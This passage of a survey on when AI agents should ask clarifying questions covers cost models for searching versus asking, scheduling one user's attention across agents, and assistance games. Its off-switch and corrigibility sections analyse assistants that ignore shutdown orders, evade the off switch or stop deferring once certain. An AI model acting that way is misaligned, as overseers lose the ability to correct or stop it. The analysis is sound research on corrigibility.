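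Tao and colleagues compared how nine models handled 146 of these ambiguous steps. Models that searched and then asked got past the step 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed directly and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly before guessing. A model that searches repeatedly has often already found that several candidates fit, but it keeps looking for evidence instead of asking the user which one they meant. In the purchasing model, p is close to zero at such a step, so further searches are wasted.

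The models chose when to search, so they may have searched more on harder steps. That could explain the small difference between the two kinds of guessing, but it is less likely to explain the advantage of asking, which was at least 29 percentage points for every model. However, Tao and colleagues designed each ambiguity so that one clue would resolve it, whereas real users may not know the answer or may give a vague one. The success rates also don't account for the user's effort.

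Searching was still necessary. When Tao and colleagues removed the search tool, the accuracy of the five models they tested fell by 13 to 41 percentage points. An agent may also need to search before it can tell that there is something to ask about, such as when a description fits two films.

### Why other work makes an agent ask sooner

An agent with plenty of other work may seem to have less reason to ask early. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that the opposite can be true. Suppose one search is enough to establish whether the records contain the detail, and the chance that they do is 0.5. A search still costs 0.1, the other three costs are 1, and the manager is available half the time. Their formulas give these expected total costs:

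| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the manager is away |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The agent should search first if it has no other work, but ask first if it has one unit of work, because it can do that work while the manager replies. The unit of work adds 0.5 periods on average if the agent searches first, since half the time it finds the limit and then needs another period for the work. It adds only 0.25 if the agent asks first, because the agent needs another period only if the manager is away and the search succeeds.

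The probability that the manager has to answer a question rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the expected number of searches falls from 1 to 0.5. With these costs, the extra work changes the agent's first move only if p is between 0.42 and 0.525. The effect is more common when the agent can search repeatedly, because each failed search delays an answer that could have arrived while the agent was working. With repeated searches, another unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings Wang, Liu and Wang examined.

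### Letting the agent withdraw its question

Now suppose the agent has one unit of work that it can continue after asking, but it can't search after asking. The average cost is 4 if it asks at once and 3.60 if it searches first, so it should search first. If it can search while it waits and withdraw the question when it finds the answer, it should ask first, at an average cost of 3.55.

The option to withdraw raises the probability that the agent sends a question from 0.5 to 1, and the probability that the manager answers from 0.5 to 0.75. This adds 0.50 in submission fees and 0.25 in answer fees. But the task finishes 0.75 periods sooner on average, which saves 0.75, and the agent saves another 0.05 by searching less. The total therefore falls by 0.05.

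That saving is small, and it disappears if the submission fee is 1.1 instead of 1. When the agent can search repeatedly, withdrawal lowers the cost by 1.9% to 6.6% on average, depending on the amount of work and how reliable the searches are. In 19% to 40% of those settings, withdrawal also increases the number of questions the user answers, so a designer who prefers whichever agent asks least would sometimes choose the one with the higher cost.

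Some tools don't let the agent do anything while it waits. The coding tool Cursor pauses the agent's turn until the user answers or skips the question, according to a reply from its makers in the support thread *Freezes on “Asking Questions” During Long Runs*. With the same figures, the best plan with this pause has a cost of 4.10. Letting the agent work while it waits lowers this to 3.60, and letting it search as well lowers it to 3.55, so most of the benefit comes from continuing to work.

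An agent that keeps working after it asks a question must be able to use an answer that arrives partway through its reasoning. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) tests this with 500 mathematics problems, each missing a detail that arrives after a set number of reasoning steps. Agents built on Qwen models could take in the new information without extra training. In a similar test with images, accuracy fell faster as the correction came later, partly because the agent sometimes answered before the correction arrived.

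### Several agents and one user

A user may have several agents waiting for answers at once. Wang, Liu and Wang give the example of a developer with two coding agents. The first is preparing a report on daily sales and needs to know which time zone to use. The second is building a checkout and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Answering either question delays the answer to the other.

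*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) measures how often people run agents side by side in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In the group that did this most, nearly 29% of users had at some point managed five or more agents at once, and about 11% had never run more than one. Most other users rarely ran several at once. Even one agent can divide a person's attention. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes users who switch to other activities while an agent runs, which fragments their attention, or who watch it and wonder whether they are wasting their time.

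It would be convenient to give each waiting question a score based on its own task, as Weitzman's rule does for boxes, and have the user answer the highest-scoring one. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no such score is always optimal. In their example, the user is always available but can answer only one question per period. The agents have no other work, and one search is enough to establish whether the records contain the missing detail. Each search costs 0.01, and each question costs 0.05 to send and 0.05 to answer. The three tasks differ in urgency and in the chance that a search succeeds:

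| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that a search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 |

These are the expected total costs if the user answers each question first and everyone then follows the best plan:

| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | n/a |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

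With only A and B waiting, the user should answer A first while B's agent searches. That search fails with probability 0.9, and B then waits another period, for a loss of 1. If the user answered B first, A's search would fail with probability only 0.25, but each period of delay to A means a loss of 4. Including fees, answering A first is better by 0.035.

Task C needs an answer from the user but must wait for any more urgent question. There is a 0.9 chance that B will need the next answer if the user answers A first, but only a 0.25 chance that A will need it if the user answers B first. Answering B first saves C an average of 0.65 periods, which is worth 0.325, more than the 0.035 advantage of answering A first. A score that ranks A above B in the first case can't rank B above A in the second, because nothing about A or B has changed.

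Such reversals are rare. Wang, Liu and Wang compared 3,942 random sets of three tasks, and adding the third task reversed the order of the other two in 2.0% of them. The reversal changed which question the user should answer first in only 0.8% of the sets. A score for each task could therefore work well in practice, even though it can't always be optimal.

### Charging each question for the delay it causes

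Finding the best plan for every agent at once soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang, Liu and Wang propose an approximation called the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It first calculates V_i, the lowest expected cost of task i if that task had the user to itself. Then, for each pair of tasks, it calculates V_ij, the lowest expected cost when the two share the user. The difference is the price of sharing:

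Δ_ij = V_ij − V_i − V_j

The policy estimates the cost of the whole set by adding the individual costs and an extra cost for each pair. Suppose two agents can do nothing without an answer, their delays cost 4 and 1 per period, and the user is available half the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, at 1 per period, so the pair's extra cost is 2. In each period, the policy chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future costs.

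The estimate is exact when at most two tasks still need their missing detail. In the example with A, B and C, one answer leaves at most two such tasks, so the policy correctly has the user answer B first. If no search can still succeed, the policy is within a factor of two of optimal. If a search might still succeed, Wang, Liu and Wang give a bound that a designer can check for a particular set of tasks, but checking it takes about as much computation as finding the best plan. It is an open problem whether any fixed factor holds in that case.

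A method that looks only at pairs of questions can miss a shortage across a larger group. Suppose twelve agents each have nine periods of other work and need one answer, and the user can answer one question per period. Nine periods aren't enough for twelve answers, but any two questions can wait several periods without harm, so the price of every pair starts at zero. If the policy postponed questions whenever its estimate showed no difference, the total cost would be 163, compared with an optimum of 114. The policy therefore breaks ties by having the user answer a question, which achieves the optimum here.

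Wang, Liu and Wang compared five policies on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. The figures show how far each policy's cost was above the optimum:

| Policy | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Same method without the prices of sharing | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Never search, ask about the most urgent task | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
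| Never search, ask in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

On average, the pairwise policy's total loss was 18% to 31% lower than that of the three simple rules. Most of this advantage comes from properly weighing whether to search, work or ask on each task. Accounting for the sharing of one person's attention reduced the loss by only 1.1% on average, but by much more in some cases. This reduction also grows with the number of agents. In a separate simulation, it rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

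Accounting for sharing mainly makes agents search more. An agent that considers only its own task ignores that a successful search also frees the user to help other agents. In one test, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol each had to choose a supplier, and a search had a 0.24 chance of finding the missing limit. With a search cost of 1.5 and the user available a quarter of the time, agents that ignored sharing never searched. Under the pairwise policy, each group of four searched 3.6 times on average and sent 3.0 questions instead of 4.0.

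The pairwise policy's cost was 11.2% lower in that setting, close to the 9.4% the model predicts. The reduction varied widely across the ten sets of tasks, mostly because of when the user happened to be available. When the user was always available and searching had a high cost, both policies asked every question without searching and had the same cost.

The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct. In the test with language models, the agents recognised all 91 documents that contained the limit and rejected all 276 sets of documents that didn't, but real records can be out of date with no sign of it, and users make mistakes. The two-Sams example showed that an error rate of 5% can remove a quarter of a question's value. The model also assumes that users answer one question at a time, while real users often check in and answer several together.

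Designers must also estimate the chances that a search will succeed and that the user will be available. Wang, Liu and Wang tested the policy with wrong estimates. Its average cost was still within 0.74% of the optimum, but the worst case was 10.3% above it, when the policy underestimated the user's availability by 0.2. With this error, the version that ignored sharing did better on average because it was more likely to ask.

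### How late an answer can still help

In this model, the agent never guesses the missing detail, so no work is wasted when the answer arrives. Many agents do guess and build on the guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes 30 actions to build a quarterly report before realising that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. The paper also measures how much an answer is worth when it arrives at different stages of a task.

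The experiment used 84 tasks from LHAW with details removed, covering short tool-use tasks, office work at a simulated company, and code repair. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, plus DeepSeek V3.2 on the tool-use tasks only. The models couldn't ask questions. A message from the user supplied the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the model normally took with full instructions. For comparison, the models also attempted each task with full instructions and, separately, without ever receiving the detail.

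Gulati and colleagues expected the value of an answer to fall as more of the agent's actions came to depend on the missing detail. The goal, meaning what the user wants delivered, affects nearly everything the agent does. An input, such as the location of some data, affects fewer steps, and the agent may find it by exploring. This table gives the proportion of tasks that a model completed at least once in three attempts:

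| When the detail arrives | Tool use, missing goal | Tool use, missing input | Code repair, missing goal | Code repair, missing input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| After 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
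| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the actions raised the success rate by 0.38, but learning it after 30% raised the rate by only 0.10. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. When the models learned early that this meant a CSV file, they produced one from the start. When they learned it only at the halfway point, two of the three had already built their work around a different format and had to discard three to five actions.

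Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs keeps its value until about the halfway point. On the tool-use tasks, it still helped at 50%, but the gain had fallen from 0.13 to 0.03. The conclusion fits code repair better, because the gain there was still 0.16 at 50%. On the office tasks, timing made little visible difference because the tasks were so hard that the models completed at most 29% of them even with full instructions.

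They also conclude that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none, but the evidence for a general rule is weak. The clearest case is a missing input on the tool-use tasks, where the success rate was 0.33 without the detail and 0.25 when it arrived after 90% of the actions. That comparison covers 28 combinations of model and task, so the difference is about two combinations. In code repair, even the latest answers about goals, inputs and constraints were better than none. A late answer can still do harm if the agent tries to patch finished work. In one office task, agents learned halfway through that a budget report should show figures in thousands, and some introduced rounding errors while converting the numbers.

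Later answers wasted more work. On the office tasks, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from 0% when the missing detail arrived after 10% of the actions to 21.7% when it arrived after 90%. In code repair, the average number of such actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. These figures may overstate the waste, because an agent can learn something useful by exploring.

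In 300 further sessions on the office tasks, Gulati and colleagues let three of the models ask questions on their own initiative and warned them that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the tool-use results are a guide, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked too late to gain much from learning the goal. Newer models have since replaced all three.

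Asking late does less damage if the agent has spent the time on work that doesn't depend on the answer. For the quarterly report, it could collect the sales records and check them for errors before it knows which kind of quarter the user means. It should ask before starting that work, so the user has time to reply before the agent needs to build the table.

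## Asking in assistance games

In the models so far, the user waits for a question and then answers it. Real users also act without being asked, such as by opening a file, rewording a request or undoing the assistant's last change, and these actions are evidence of what they want. An assistance game is a model with two players, a user and an assistant, who share a reward that only the user knows. The assistant asks a question when that is the best way to earn the reward, so the designer doesn't need a separate rule for asking.

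### The game and the ask-or-act problem

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game to improve on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals by watching them act. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning can learn that the person wants coffee. It should then help the person get coffee, and not start wanting coffee itself. The game has these parts:

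- states s of the world
- a set of actions for the user and another for the assistant
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a set of possible intents θ, with probabilities that both players know
- a reward R(s, a_U, a_A; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and the intent, and which both players receive
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less

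At the start, only the user learns θ. At each step, both players act and see what the other did. Because they share the reward, the assistant has a reason to learn θ and the user has a reason to teach it.

To compute what the assistant should do, a designer usually fixes a model of the user, π(a_U | s, θ), which gives the probability of each user action in each state for each intent. The assistant then faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is θ, and the assistant updates its belief after every user action:

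new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) π(a_U | s, θ)

Rohin Shah and colleagues proved this equivalence in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020).

The ask-or-act problem is a special case of the assistance game. Suppose the assistant can only ask questions until it acts, and acting ends the task. Questions change nothing in the world and have a cost c(q). The user only answers questions, truthfully, giving answer y with a known probability P(y | q, θ). If later rewards count in full, only the belief changes from one step to the next, and the POMDP's Bellman equation becomes the equation for repeated questions from the section on optimal stopping. With one question and a fully revealing answer, it simplifies to the rule of asking when c < (1 − p)(G + L), as long as acting beats doing nothing. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* defines a conversational assistance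 game that lies between the ask-or-act problem and the general assistance game. Its reward is also the value of the finished task minus the cost of messages, but the assistant can change the outside world during the conversation, and the user may correct the assistant after it acts.

### What the user does unasked

In the example of the two Sams, suppose the user was reading the client's contract just before typing "Tell Sam the meeting has moved". If 60% of users who mean the client would have been reading it, compared with 10% of users who mean the colleague, the probability that the user means the client rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Messaging either Sam without asking then has a negative expected value, so the assistant should do nothing unless it gets an answer. Asking "Which Sam?" is therefore worth 10 instead of 6.

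Leaving something out can also be evidence. Suppose users who mean the client add a surname three times out of four, while users who mean the colleague never do. A request that says only "Sam" then raises the probability that the user means the colleague from 0.8 to 0.94, and the value of the question falls to 1.8. An assistant that ignored the wording of the request would ask too often.

The game assumes that users know their own intent from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption and studies a robot that helps a person who is still learning by trial and error which options they like. Asking such a person what they prefer may be less useful than helping them try options.

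### Users who teach

A user who knows that the assistant is watching may choose actions to show it what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. First the person makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

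If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. But a robot that sees two staples will infer a strong preference and make 90 more, which are worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's. In the best joint plan, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

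The same paper tested teaching in simulations of a robot that learns to navigate a grid. A user who only shows the best route goes straight to the most valuable spot and stays there, so the robot learns less about the rest of the grid than it would from a user who teaches by visiting several good spots. Across 500 random sets of preferences, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations. The simulated user knew exactly which learning algorithm the robot used, which real users rarely know.

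A person can sometimes show a robot their goal without extra effort. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot finishing a structure that starts as two stacked blocks. Shape A needs two more blocks beside the stack, and shape B needs one beside it and one on top. The person places one block, and then the robot places the last one. Someone who wants A must start at the side, while someone who wants B can start in either position, so starting on top shows the robot that the goal is B.

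Suppose the robot assumes that the person acts as if alone, and it starts with a belief b that the person wants A. After the robot sees a block at the side, its belief in A rises to at most 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.2, its belief rises to at most one third, so it puts its own block on top and builds B. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot also completes B. The person cannot get shape A when b is below one third.

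A robot reasons differently if it expects the person to teach it. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear by placing a block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. With this convention, the person can get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning is optimal whenever each intent has its own signalling actions and signalling doesn't make the task any worse. They also give a fast algorithm for checking whether a game meets these conditions, in which case the assistant doesn't need to ask anything.

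The convention fails if the person isn't teaching. If 20% of people want A, and those who want B choose between the side and the top at random, the robot that expects teaching builds the right shape only 60% of the time. The other robot always builds B and is right 80% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the person can at least control the outcome when the robot responds to signals. Their tests are calculations with ideal users, so it is still unclear how quickly people would learn the convention.

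### Giving the user a veto

An assistant can also let the user check its plan before it acts. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed this option to find out when an AI system would let people switch it off. The assistant is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the user. It can act at once, propose the action and wait, or do nothing. If it waits, the user either allows the action or switches the assistant off, which has a value of 0.

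A user who judges correctly allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). Acting at once is worth the average of U, and doing nothing is worth 0. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is at least as good as acting or doing nothing. It is strictly better than both if U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the theorem about free information, with the user's decision as the information.

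In the two-Sams example, the assistant could show the user a message addressed to the colleague and wait for a veto. The message is right with probability 0.8 and the user blocks it otherwise, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, compared with 4 for sending it unchecked. Asking "Which Sam?" is worth 10. Waiting is worth 2 less than asking because the off-switch game ends when the user blocks the message, so one time in five nobody hears about the meeting. Asking is better unless answering the question takes at least 2 units more effort than checking the draft. If the assistant could write to the client after a veto, waiting would also be worth 10.

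Users also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a user who allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A user with a low β rarely errs, and a user with a very high β decides almost at random. For the message to the colleague, these are the results:

| β | Chance that the user blocks the right message | Chance that the user allows the wrong one | Value of waiting |
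|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 3.9 |

In the last row, waiting for the user is worth less than the 4 from sending the message unchecked, so an assistant that maximises expected value would send it without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

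If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better of acting and doing nothing is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(the user overrules the assistant)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better. The first term grows with the assistant's uncertainty and the quality of the user's judgement. The second is what the assistant would lose if the user overruled it at random. As σ² approaches zero, only the second term is left, so an assistant that is certain has no reason to wait for a user who might be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for an assistant that estimates the user's utilities from stated preferences. With an imperfect user, the assistant keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain.

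In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, greater uncertainty made the assistant more willing to wait, but it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Uncertainty beyond that level reduced value more when the assistant had more actions to choose from.

### Acting before the questions are finished

Many systems first learn what people want and then act on it. Shah and colleagues call this reward learning and argue that an assistant should instead learn and act at the same time. An assistant in an assistance game can still ask all its questions first, so the best plan in the game is at least as good as asking everything first. Two of their kitchen examples show why it can be better.

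In one assistance game, a robot is baking a pie for someone who is at work and can't answer questions. It doesn't know which filling she wants, but every pie needs a crust, so it makes the crust and asks about the filling when she gets home. A robot that had to learn her preferences before acting would have to wait until then to start.

In the other, the robot may find worms in the apples and doesn't know whether the person would want them composted or thrown away. It asks only if it finds worms. Suppose the chance of worms is 0.1, the answer is worth 6 if there are any, and asking subtracts 1. Asking in advance has a net value of 0.1 × 6 − 1 = −0.4. Planning to ask if worms turn up has a net value of 0.1 × (6 − 1) = 0.5. The advantage depends on the person being available when the robot finds worms. If she weren't, the robot would have to guess.

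*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) examines an extreme case, in which the assistant can learn nothing about the user's intent until a fixed time and then learns it exactly. Until then, it should keep good plans available for every intent it considers possible, and afterwards it should carry out the best plan for the actual one. Suppose a user asks an assistant to clear some old photos and then boards a plane. The user is equally likely to want them deleted or archived. Deleting them is worth 10 in the first case and −50 in the second, so deleting them now is worth −20 on average. If the assistant can instead move them to a recoverable folder and finish the job properly after the flight, it gets 10 whichever the user wanted. If using the folder reduces the value by 1, that plan is worth 9.

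### When the assistant is wrong about the user

These results depend on the assistant's probabilities. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.8 chance that the user means the colleague, but the assistant puts it at 0.99. It values "Which Sam?" at 0.3 instead of 6. If asking lowers the payoff by 1, the assistant never asks, and its average payoff per request is 5 lower than if it had asked.

A mistaken model of the user has the same effect. The assistant that takes a bare "Sam" as evidence that the user means the colleague values the question at 1.8. But if users who mean the client don't actually add surnames, the question is still worth 6. With a penalty of 2 for asking, the assistant sends the message without asking and does 4 worse on average than if it had asked.

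*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that such errors can also make an assistant ignore instructions (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning). In Carey's example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Going ahead with a plan is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, while a safe alternative is worth 1. With probability 0.1, the programmers have made a sign error, in which case the assistant believes that going ahead is worth 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1.

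The faulty assistant expects to gain at least 2 from going ahead, whatever the value of θ. It treats an instruction to take the safe alternative or shut down only as evidence about θ, which cannot change its decision, so it goes ahead anyway. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average. The user can never gain more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value whatever the user does. For the same reason, the assistant would expect no benefit from asking about θ.

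A shutdown command that the assistant must obey solves this version of the problem. The user can order the safe alternative and then a shutdown. A working assistant yields 1 and a faulty one yields 0, so the expected value is 0.9. But if the faulty assistant can take a route on which the user has no chance to shut it down, it will. Carey also considers rewarding the assistant for shutting down. A large reward makes even a working assistant shut down. If the reward equals what the assistant expects to get otherwise, its choice depends on incidental details, such as whether avoiding the button brings a tiny gain or loss.

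Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether an assistant's freedom to overrule the user is desirable, as Smitha Milli and colleagues argued in 2017, or a flaw, as Carey argued. Milli and colleagues proved that an assistant with correct beliefs never does worse, on average, by departing from the user's orders. Carey answers that an off switch is meant for cases where the designers got something wrong, which the proof doesn't cover.

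Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for errors in the assistant's model. The assistant obeys every order for a while, then checks how well its model would have predicted those orders. This would catch a wrong estimate of how often users mean the client, but it would miss an error that matters only in situations that haven't come up yet. Carey objects that an assistant protected against some kinds of error remains exposed to all the others. This is a good reason to keep some limits outside the calculation, like the rule that an assistant must not make a payment without permission.

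### When there is nothing left to learn

Another objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference, after an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. An assistant in these models defers to the user because the user has information it lacks. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn from the user, it gains nothing by asking questions or accepting a veto, so it stops deferring.

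The usual reply is that an assistant with correct beliefs will by then know what the user wants, so it no longer needs to defer. This is reasonable for the two Sams, since asking again after the user has said "the colleague" would be a nuisance. But an assistant that has become certain of the wrong thing also stops deferring, and it can't tell from its own certainty whether it is right.

The assistant could also be unsure what the user wants and yet expect no useful information from the user's replies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of the off-switch game, in which the user's decision is the assistant's only source of information. If the assistant could learn about U from another source, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

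A designer could require the assistant to always keep some doubt, for instance because people change their minds. If the assistant never puts the chance that it has the wrong Sam below 5%, a fully revealing answer is worth at least 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. Asking costs 1, so the assistant will always ask. But if the true chance of error is only 1%, these questions do the user more harm than good. The assistant will also keep deferring only if it believes the answers are informative.

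### Guarantees for agents that ask for help

Other researchers have looked for guarantees that don't require a correct prior over intents. Their agents can ask a mentor, who may be a person, what to do in the current situation.

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter describe an agent that considers a set of plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the worst of them. When its prospects look poor, it can hand the decision to a mentor. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an unprecedented kind of event. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of deferring falls to zero. The proof assumes that one of the agent's models is correct, and the agent requires too much computation to be practical.

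*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), by Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell, considers an agent whose mistakes may be irreparable. The agent tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. This product reflects how small risks build up. For example, an agent with a 1% risk per round has only a 5% chance of surviving 300 rounds. The paper proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking for help in a fixed share of rounds or almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

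The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and what is right in one situation is nearly right in similar ones. The share of rounds in which it asks and its shortfall compared with the mentor can then both approach zero. Before acting, the agent asks unless it has seen the mentor take the same action in a similar situation. An assistant that deletes files could similarly check with the user the first time it encounters each kind of file.

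The two guarantees protect against different errors. Cohen and Hutter's agent needs no information about which outcomes are bad, but its set of models must include a correct one. Plaut and colleagues' agent relies on a reliable measure of similarity instead of a model of the world. Both agents need a mentor who knows what is safe, and unlike the rule for asking, neither weighs the mentor's time against the stakes.

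### Making the game solvable

Finding the best plan for both players is much harder than finding the assistant's best response to a fixed user. A joint plan must specify what the user would do under every possible intent. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the number of options at each step as

(user's actions)^(number of intents) × (assistant's actions)

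With four user actions, ten intents and five assistant actions, there are already about 5.2 million ways to choose one user action for each intent and one assistant action. The paper offers a more efficient method, but planning over beliefs is still too slow for an assistant that has to respond immediately.

If the same two players meet many times, they can learn to coordinate instead. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient learning methods for both players. The benchmark is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint plan would have achieved. Over T meetings, the total shortfall from that benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per meeting shrinks towards zero. The total grows only as √T if the players agree in advance on a code that links the user's actions to the assistant's plans. However,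 the user also has to follow a prescribed learning method, which few people would do.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a fixed model of the user and solved a far larger game than earlier researchers had. A player builds a house in Minecraft, a video game about placing and breaking blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The building space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten block types including air. This allows more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. Both players gain one point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each wrong change.

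Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error from the reward alone. Most early guesses about where to put a block are wrong, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. The best of several versions built only 7% of the house. Some versions rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this abandons the shared reward and could give an assistant a reason to keep the player from building.

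AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. This search requires predicting each move's reward and what happens next, which in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict, from the game so far, which type of block belongs in each position, what the player will do next, which action the assistant should take, and how much reward will follow. The search uses these predictions to compare plans, and its results train the network. With the same simulated player, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 200 to 158.

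Designing the user model required as much care as designing the algorithm. Models that built houses as efficiently as possible predicted people's actions poorly. Models trained to imitate 18 recorded games by five people predicted actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The best compromise, a model that combined imitation with search, completed 75% of a house on its own in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real players.

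Laidlaw and colleagues used this model as the player to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained the way companies commonly train language models. The first assistant predicts what the player will do next and acts when it is confident, like an autocomplete tool. The second starts from the first and also learns to imitate an expert human helper.

| Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Share built by the assistant |
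|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | n/a |
| Predicts the player | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a human study, each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then alone and with each of three helpers in random order. On a five-point scale, participants rated the helpfulness of the imitating assistant at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and an expert human at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

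The experiment shows that an assistant can learn a complicated goal by watching, but we learn little from it about when to ask, because the assistant could not send messages. Mistakes were also easy to fix, since breaking a misplaced block takes one action. In such a task, even an assistant that could ask would often do best to guess and accept correction, as with the "undo send" button.

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how the method could train a language model. Messages would be the actions, and written task descriptions would be the hidden goals. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. They expect such an assistant to ask clarifying questions, because it would earn its reward at the end of the conversation instead of after each reply. They haven't tested this. The assistant would also learn to ask questions that suit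 the simulated user.

A designer choosing between search models and assistance games has to weigh the extra information in the user's behaviour against the difficulty of modelling it:

| | Search models | Assistance games |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant must know | The probability of each intent, the value of each outcome, and how likely each answer is | All of that, and how the user behaves under each intent |
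| Cost of a question | A number that the designer sets for each question | Part of the shared reward, including any delay or lost opportunity |
| Treatment of the user | A source of answers when asked | A player who also acts, corrects and may teach |
| Reason to ask | The answer is worth more than its cost | The same, compared also with watching, waiting or accepting a correction |
| Typical failure | Ignores evidence from unprompted behaviour | Misreads that behaviour and becomes too confident to ask |
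| Tractability | Easy for one question or independent boxes, hard for many linked options | Hard in general, but manageable with a fixed user model and approximate planning |

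## Estimating the value of a question with a language model

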